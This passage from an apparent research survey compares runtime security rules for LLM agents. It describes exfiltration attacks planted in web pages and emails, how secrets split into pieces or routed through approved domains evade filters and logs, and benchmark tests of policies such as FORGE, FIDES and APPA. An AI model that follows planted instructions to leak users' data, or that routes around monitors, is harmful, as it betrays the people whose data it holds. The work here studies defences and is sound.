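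Sending the secret in four pieces made the attack less reliable but the secret harder to recognise. A request arrived in 99% of the one-piece runs and 77% of the four-piece runs. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 96.7% of the one-piece runs and 26.3% of the four-piece runs. For the first three requests of the four-piece runs taken together, Lan and colleagues report 15.8%. Under their definition, this figure cannot be lower than the one for the first request alone, so the figures on recognisable data need caution. The arrival rates do not depend on them.

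The event-order rule treats a four-character fragment the same as a whole key. In this test, the secret was in the context from the start, so the monitor's bit would have had to start at 1. The monitor would then have refused every request that leaked data, and the agent could still have summarised the page, because the software had already fetched it. The operator would only have had to exempt that first fetch, whose address came from the user.

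The software fetches the preview without a request from the model, so a monitor that records only the model's tool calls would have no record of untrusted text entering the context. A rule that blocks actions only after an untrusted read would then never take effect.

An agent can leave a record of a leak even when its reply is harmless. In Lan and colleagues' test, the agent sent the data by calling a tool, so a full trace of its calls would have contained each request and its address. In the image cases, the user's browser makes the request, so it appears in a log of the browser's traffic but not in the agent's trace. For EchoLeak and SearchLeak, however, that log would show a visit to Microsoft, because Microsoft's servers passed the data on.

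A company's own logs would contain no trace of ShadowLeak. Radware points out that OpenAI's servers opened the page, so neither the company's network gateway nor software on the employee's computer could detect the leak. Lan and colleagues had a complete record because they owned the server that received the data, which the attacker would own in a real attack. This also limits what one can conclude from the lack of known victims. Microsoft and Slack run the servers involved and could look for traces, but a customer of a research agent could lose data this way without seeing any sign of it.

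Lan and colleagues also tested several defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. When the agent's instructions warned it not to obey web pages, data still got out in 20 runs. Marking the page's text as untrusted had no effect, and with both measures, data got out in 17 runs. A list of permitted domains stopped every attempt, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. They warn that attackers can route data through approved sites, as happened in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

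Their results for filters that inspect outgoing addresses are harder to interpret. No data got out, but the agent tried to send some in only 23% of runs with a keyword filter and in none with a filter for random-looking strings, compared with every run without defences. A filter that acts after the model has chosen an address should not change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such addresses when a filter is active, but they do not explain how information about the filter would reach the model.

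The 88.1% came from a test of a small model whose instructions contained little beyond the format for tool calls, with the secret in plain view, so the figure is not an estimate for commercial products. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models might be easier to attack because they follow instructions better, but did not test any.

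## Measured security and utility of event-order and value-level rules

Few studies have run an event-order rule and a value-level rule on the same agent and the same tasks. The verdicts on the seven leaks above come from reasoning about how each rule works rather than from tests. The closest to a direct comparison is an experiment in which Palumbo and colleagues used their monitor FORGE to enforce two policies in the AgentDojo benchmark. Other studies test only one kind of rule, or count the runs a rule would have flagged without stopping the agent.

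### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email, a calendar and files. The agent receives one request from a simulated user, such as deleting the largest file, and calls its tools without consulting the user again. In an attacked run, the tool results also contain an instruction with a different goal, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris.

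AgentDojo checks separately whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Either number means little without the other, because an agent that refuses to do anything scores zero on both. Models also fail some tasks with no rule in place, so the utility lost to a rule is the drop from that model's own baseline, not from 100%.

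Neither score measures information flow in the sense of noninterference. AgentDojo doesn't repeat a task with a different secret, so it wouldn't detect the large-room booking in run D. It also checks only for harm that an attacker has requested. If an assistant confused two recipients and sent the caterer the salaries in a benign run, AgentDojo would at most record a failed task. A rule against sending after a secret read would stop that email too, but this wouldn't improve either score.

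### Two policies on one engine

In their 2026 experiment, Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo's own agent with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They ran five sweeps of each configuration, with 97 benign runs and 949 attacked runs per sweep. All the configurations in the table include a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Configuration | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Mean time per run |
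|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime policy | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| Context-level policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| Per-argument provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

Both FORGE policies stopped nearly all the attacks, and the difference between their attack success rates, 0.6% and 0.9%, is within the variation from sweep to sweep. The policies differed much more in utility. Out of 97 ordinary tasks, the agent completed about 81 with no policy, 61 under the provenance policy and 32 under the context-level policy. Without the repeated request, benign utility was 79.0% with no policy, 57.3% under the provenance policy and 32.2% under the context-level policy, and attack success was 25.2%, 1.7% and 1.5%, respectively.

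The context-level policy enforces FIDES's two rules, on untrusted influence and on permitted readers, with one label for everything the agent has read. AgentDojo's agent reads every tool result in one conversation, so the rule against untrusted influence on consequential calls, such as payments, amounts to an event-order rule:

□(consequential call → ¬◆ untrusted read)

After reading one customer's email, an agent can no longer make a payment that the user requested before the email arrived. The agent that Costa and colleagues built for FIDES avoids some of these refusals by hiding untrusted results behind variable names. Palumbo and colleagues applied only the policy, to an agent without that feature, so the 33.2% figure does not measure FIDES as a whole.

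Refusals explain nearly all the lost utility. Of the 485 benign runs in the five sweeps, FORGE refused at least one call in 287 under the context-level policy, and the agent still completed the task in only 10 of those. Under the provenance policy, it refused a call in 151 runs, and the agent still completed the task in 36. The reported averages imply that, in runs without a refusal, the agent completed about 76% of tasks under the context-level policy and 80% under the provenance policy, both close to the 83.7% it reached with no policy. The low recovery rate under the context-level policy fits the earlier result that further reading cannot lift a context-level block. Under the provenance policy, an agent that picked the wrong target can try again with the right one.

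The provenance policy is the one that checks a call's destination and target against the user's request and the operator's records. For AgentDojo it has two further conditions:

- The user must have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion, a cancellation or a change of password. FORGE looks for this only in the user's original request, so a web page can't supply the consent.

- An agent that has read untrusted content may fetch a web page only if the address comes from a trusted source, or if the user asked for browsing and the address carries no data from the context.

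The policy gains its 29 percentage points by letting the agent continue after it has read something untrusted. The policy still doesn't check the body of an email, and AgentDojo's attacks mostly test whether a stranger's text can steer the agent, so the result is little evidence of how much a rule on secrets would reduce utility. That reduction depends on how often an agent has to write to outsiders after reading something confidential.

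A separate, very small test in the same paper does involve secrets. A GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document and email the summary, and it could open files classified up to top secret. In the attacked version, the document told it to send merger plans to an outside address for a supposed compliance audit. When the only defence was a warning in its instructions, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Three FORGE configurations prevented this in all fifteen of their trials. Two used a version of "no write down", and the third blocked external emails once the agent had read both untrusted and sensitive data. The agent also completed the harmless version every time, but that version involved emailing a colleague inside the company. The test has no counterpart to run A, in which a harmless email goes to an outsider after a secret read.

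Some of the remaining successful attacks on AgentDojo count as successes only because of how it scores them. In one Slack attack, AgentDojo counts an attempted call as a success even if a monitor blocks it. When Palumbo and colleagues counted fully blocked attacks as failures, the attack success rates fell to 0.3% for the context-level policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The remaining attacks needed no tool call. In one travel task, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply, which FORGE did not check. The EchoLeak and Slack AI leaks also went through displayed replies.

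Without the repeated request, the provenance policy also allowed a few hotel bookings that the attacker had asked for. The user wanted a hotel on the same dates within a price limit, and the policy had no condition on price. Adding one would fix that case, but there will be others like it, because this kind of policy has to anticipate how users describe what they want. The policy was written for AgentDojo, and it would probably refuse more harmless calls, or miss more harmful ones, on tasks it was not designed for.

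With the tool filter, a language model reads the user's request before the agent starts and picks the tools that the agent may use. The filter considers neither the order of events nor the origin of values. It kept benign utility at 73.4%, higher than under either FORGE policy, and cut attack success from 14.1% to 3.1%. But it cannot stop an attack that uses only tools that the task needs. An assistant that must email the caterer needs the email tool, and that tool alone is enough to send the salaries out in run B.

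### Replaying recorded runs

Testing a rule on recorded runs takes less computation than running the agent again. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a paper for a November 2026 workshop, using runs that AgentDojo's developers had published. They checked the runs with MonPoly, a program that compares a recorded sequence of events against rules in a temporal logic. They ran no language model, so the results show when a rule would have raised an alarm but not what the agent would have done next.

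Five general rules each require earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending or sharing data, or changing settings or devices. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced the runs.

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
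| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| All four | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |

Across recorded runs from 22 models, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs. For GPT-4o, they first flagged a problem before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. In both cases, a monitor that checks calls before they run could still block the last harmful call.

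Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the lack of approvals in the recordings. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs could contain an approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start. A rule that allows payments only after approval therefore forbids all payments. A list of forbidden kinds of tool would give the same verdicts without any temporal logic. The rules did so badly in banking because the user's ordinary requests there are also payments.

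The figures are therefore poor evidence about the office assistant's rule, which forbids sending after a secret read. That rule blocks too little if a recording omits secret reads, whereas a rule that requires approval blocks too much if a recording omits approvals. A test of the office assistant's rule would need recordings that mark which reads were secret and which recipients were outsiders.

A better test of approval rules would need a user who can answer. Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent talks with a simulated customer. In 52.5% of these runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so neither benchmark alone can measure both how often users give permission and how many attacks a rule would stop.

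The replay's results also depended heavily on sorting events into the right types. The program recognised an approval by looking for certain strings in a tool's name. One of them was "ack", for "acknowledge", which also appears in the name of the tool that invites a user to Slack. Every invitation therefore counted as an approval and silenced the rules for the rest of that run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a similar error, the share of successful attacks flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. An operator who made the same mistake in a live monitor would have no table of known attacks to check against.

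### The same calls, with a different payee

Two of the recorded banking runs resemble runs A and B. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that also appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, an email contains an instruction to pay a difference, and the money goes to an account that appears only in the text of that email. The order of events is identical, so a rule based only on kinds of events must treat the two runs alike.

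Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules that also refer to the values. One flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the account's structured records. Another flags an email only if the recipient has never appeared in a structured field such as a contact or a meeting participant.

| GPT-4o runs | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
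| Banking | Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office | Any outgoing data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, the new rule removes nearly half the false alarms and loses about a tenth of the detections. There are only 25 benign banking runs and 46 benign office runs, so the change for GPT-4o is only five runs in banking and two in the office. The pooled recordings from all models give stronger evidence. Of 700 benign banking runs, the payee rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged, and of 1,376 benign office runs, the recipient rule cleared 37. Neither rule could add a false alarm, because each flags only a subset of what the general rule flags.

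This improvement depends on the records being trustworthy. Text planted in data the agent reads could make a naive version of these rules accept an attacker's payee or recipient as known. A stricter version prevented this in the tested cases by trusting only answers to lookups the agent itself had made.

The general rules' success at spotting attacks by type of action also reflects how AgentDojo is built. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) examined 1,220 single steps that other researchers had extracted from AgentDojo runs and labelled safe or unsafe. They built a table that lists whether each tool's steps are more often safe or unsafe, and used it to predict the labels of other steps. The predictions did not use the user's request, earlier events or the values in the call.

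The table scored an F1 of 0.901. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe steps that raise an alarm) into one number between 0 and 1. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested the table on a setting whose tools they had not used to build it, F1 fell to 0.495. A rule can thus look good on AgentDojo because its writer knows which of the benchmark's tools attackers use. Anyone who reports a new policy's score on AgentDojo should write the policy using three of the four settings and test it on the fourth.

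### FIDES in other researchers' tests

Two groups have compared their own systems with FIDES. Both set up FIDES themselves, and the results depend heavily on how they did it.

In April 2026, Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint and FIDES on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, using an agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928 and FIDES scored 0.522.

The version of FIDES tested on TaintBench treated a path from a source call to a sink call as strong evidence of a flow, much as an event-order rule does. TaintBench is designed to expose this error. Half its scenarios, 200 in all, contain no flow, and many of those include both a source and a sink. FIDES raised 106 false alarms in these 200 scenarios. This supports the general point about run A, that a read followed by a send is weak evidence that the read influenced the send.

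The exact score deserves less weight. A program that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the FIDES baseline's. That baseline raised no alarms in four of the twenty agent frameworks, which may reflect how it was fitted to those frameworks more than FIDES itself. On the basic version of InjecAgent, an older public benchmark that tests only whether the agent did something unsafe, NeuroTaint had an F1 of 0.994 and FIDES had 0.993.

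Cai and colleagues repeated the TaintBench test with newer models running the agent:

| Agent's model | NeuroTaint, F1 | FIDES, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.912 | 0.492 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.656 | 0.333 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.678 | 0.343 |

The drop does not necessarily mean that either system got worse at detecting flows. TaintBench labels each scenario in advance according to whether the untrusted content should reach the sink. If a stronger model ignores the planted instruction, nothing flows, but the scenario still counts as a miss. This does not affect precision, which stayed high for NeuroTaint, at 0.884 with Sonnet and 0.889 with Opus. Separating worse detection from models ignoring the instruction would require labeling each run by what happened in it.

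Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with FIDES in July 2026, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They tested two FIDES setups built with Microsoft's agent framework. The first tracks labels and blocks calls. The second also hides restricted values from the planning model and uses an isolated model to read them, which makes it a value-level design. APPA keeps one label for the whole conversation, but offers child contexts, approvals and sanitizers as ways around a block.

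The evaluation used Bench-Corp, a set of office tasks created for the study, and AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks based on a list of common risks for agents. In half the runs, the agent's instructions encouraged it to follow instructions found in what it read. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models.

| Benchmark and instructions | APPA: utility / attack success | FIDES, blocking only | FIDES with hidden values |
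|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-Corp, standard | 87–90% / 0% | 41–42% / 30–34% | 36–46% / 27–35% |
| Bench-Corp, encouraged | 89–91% / 0% | 36–45% / 26–35% | 38–43% / 29–31% |
| AgentThreatBench, standard | 64–76% / 0% | 56–73% / 0–1% | 27–66% / 0–3% |
| AgentThreatBench, encouraged | 69–77% / 0% | 61–74% / 25–31% | 24–74% / 5–25% |

On Bench-Corp, APPA lost almost no utility. Agents without its protections completed 90.0–92.5% of tasks, and 30.0–39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. The FIDES versions let through about as many attacks as no protection and completed fewer than half the tasks. This suggests that the policies did not fit the tasks. According to Kravchenko and colleagues, the FIDES policies they tested could not express several of Bench-Corp's requirements, such as sending something exactly once or only after a certain step.

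The results are closer on AgentThreatBench. With DeepSeek and standard instructions, the simpler FIDES version completed 72.5% of tasks and APPA completed 64.2%. The gap comes entirely from tasks that involve stored memories. That FIDES version didn't check what passed from memory to the user, so it completed all 150 memory runs, while APPA completed 71. When the instructions encouraged the agent to obey what it read, the missing check let 103 of 150 memory attacks succeed.

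In FORGE's experiment, checking individual arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with one label for the whole context, but on Bench-Corp a design with one label for each context completed about twice as many tasks as a design that hides individual values. Together with APPA's drop when the agent gets no list of ways around a block, this suggests that much of the utility lost to a rule depends on what the agent can do after a refusal, and not only on how finely the rule tracks data.

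APPA had no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. If those runs were independent, the true attack success rate would probably be below 0.3%. But they repeat only 44 task designs, so the result is much weaker evidence about new kinds of attack.

Kravchenko and colleagues say they left out AgentDojo because frontier models already resist its attack texts, with an attack success rate of 0% even without a defence. If so, the fall from 14.1% to below 1% in FORGE's experiment would not recur with a 2026 model, because the attacks would already fail. The rule could well still refuse tasks, since its refusals don't depend on the attacks. Resistance to published attack texts is also limited evidence of security, because an attacker can write a new text for a particular product, as Radware did when it got data out of ChatGPT's research agent.

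### Which figures can be set side by side

| Comparison | Models and date | What the figures support | What they do not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE's context-level policy and its provenance policy | GPT-4o (August 2024 version); 2026 | After untrusted reading, checking arguments costs far fewer tasks than blocking every consequential call | The cost of rules about secrets, or the performance of FIDES with hidden variables |
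| General approval rules and rules about payees or recipients, in the replay | GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and other recorded models; November 2026 | Using values removes some false alarms at a small loss of detection | How many tasks an agent would complete under either rule |
| The replay and FORGE's experiment | Two versions of GPT-4o | Nothing by direct comparison | One counts alarms on recordings and the other counts completed tasks, with different sets of attacks |
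| NeuroTaint and FIDES on TaintBench | GPT-4.1-mini; April 2026 | A source followed by a sink is weak evidence of a flow | How well FIDES prevents attacks |
| TaintBench scores with different agent models | GPT-4.1-mini to Claude Opus 4.6; April 2026 | Which detector does better with a given model | Whether a detector gets worse as models improve |
| APPA and two versions of FIDES | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash; July 2026 | Ways around a block preserve much of an agent's usefulness on these tasks | A ranking of APPA and FIDES with policies written for the same requirements |
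| APPA and FORGE | Models two years apart | Nothing by direct comparison | They share no benchmark, model or attack |
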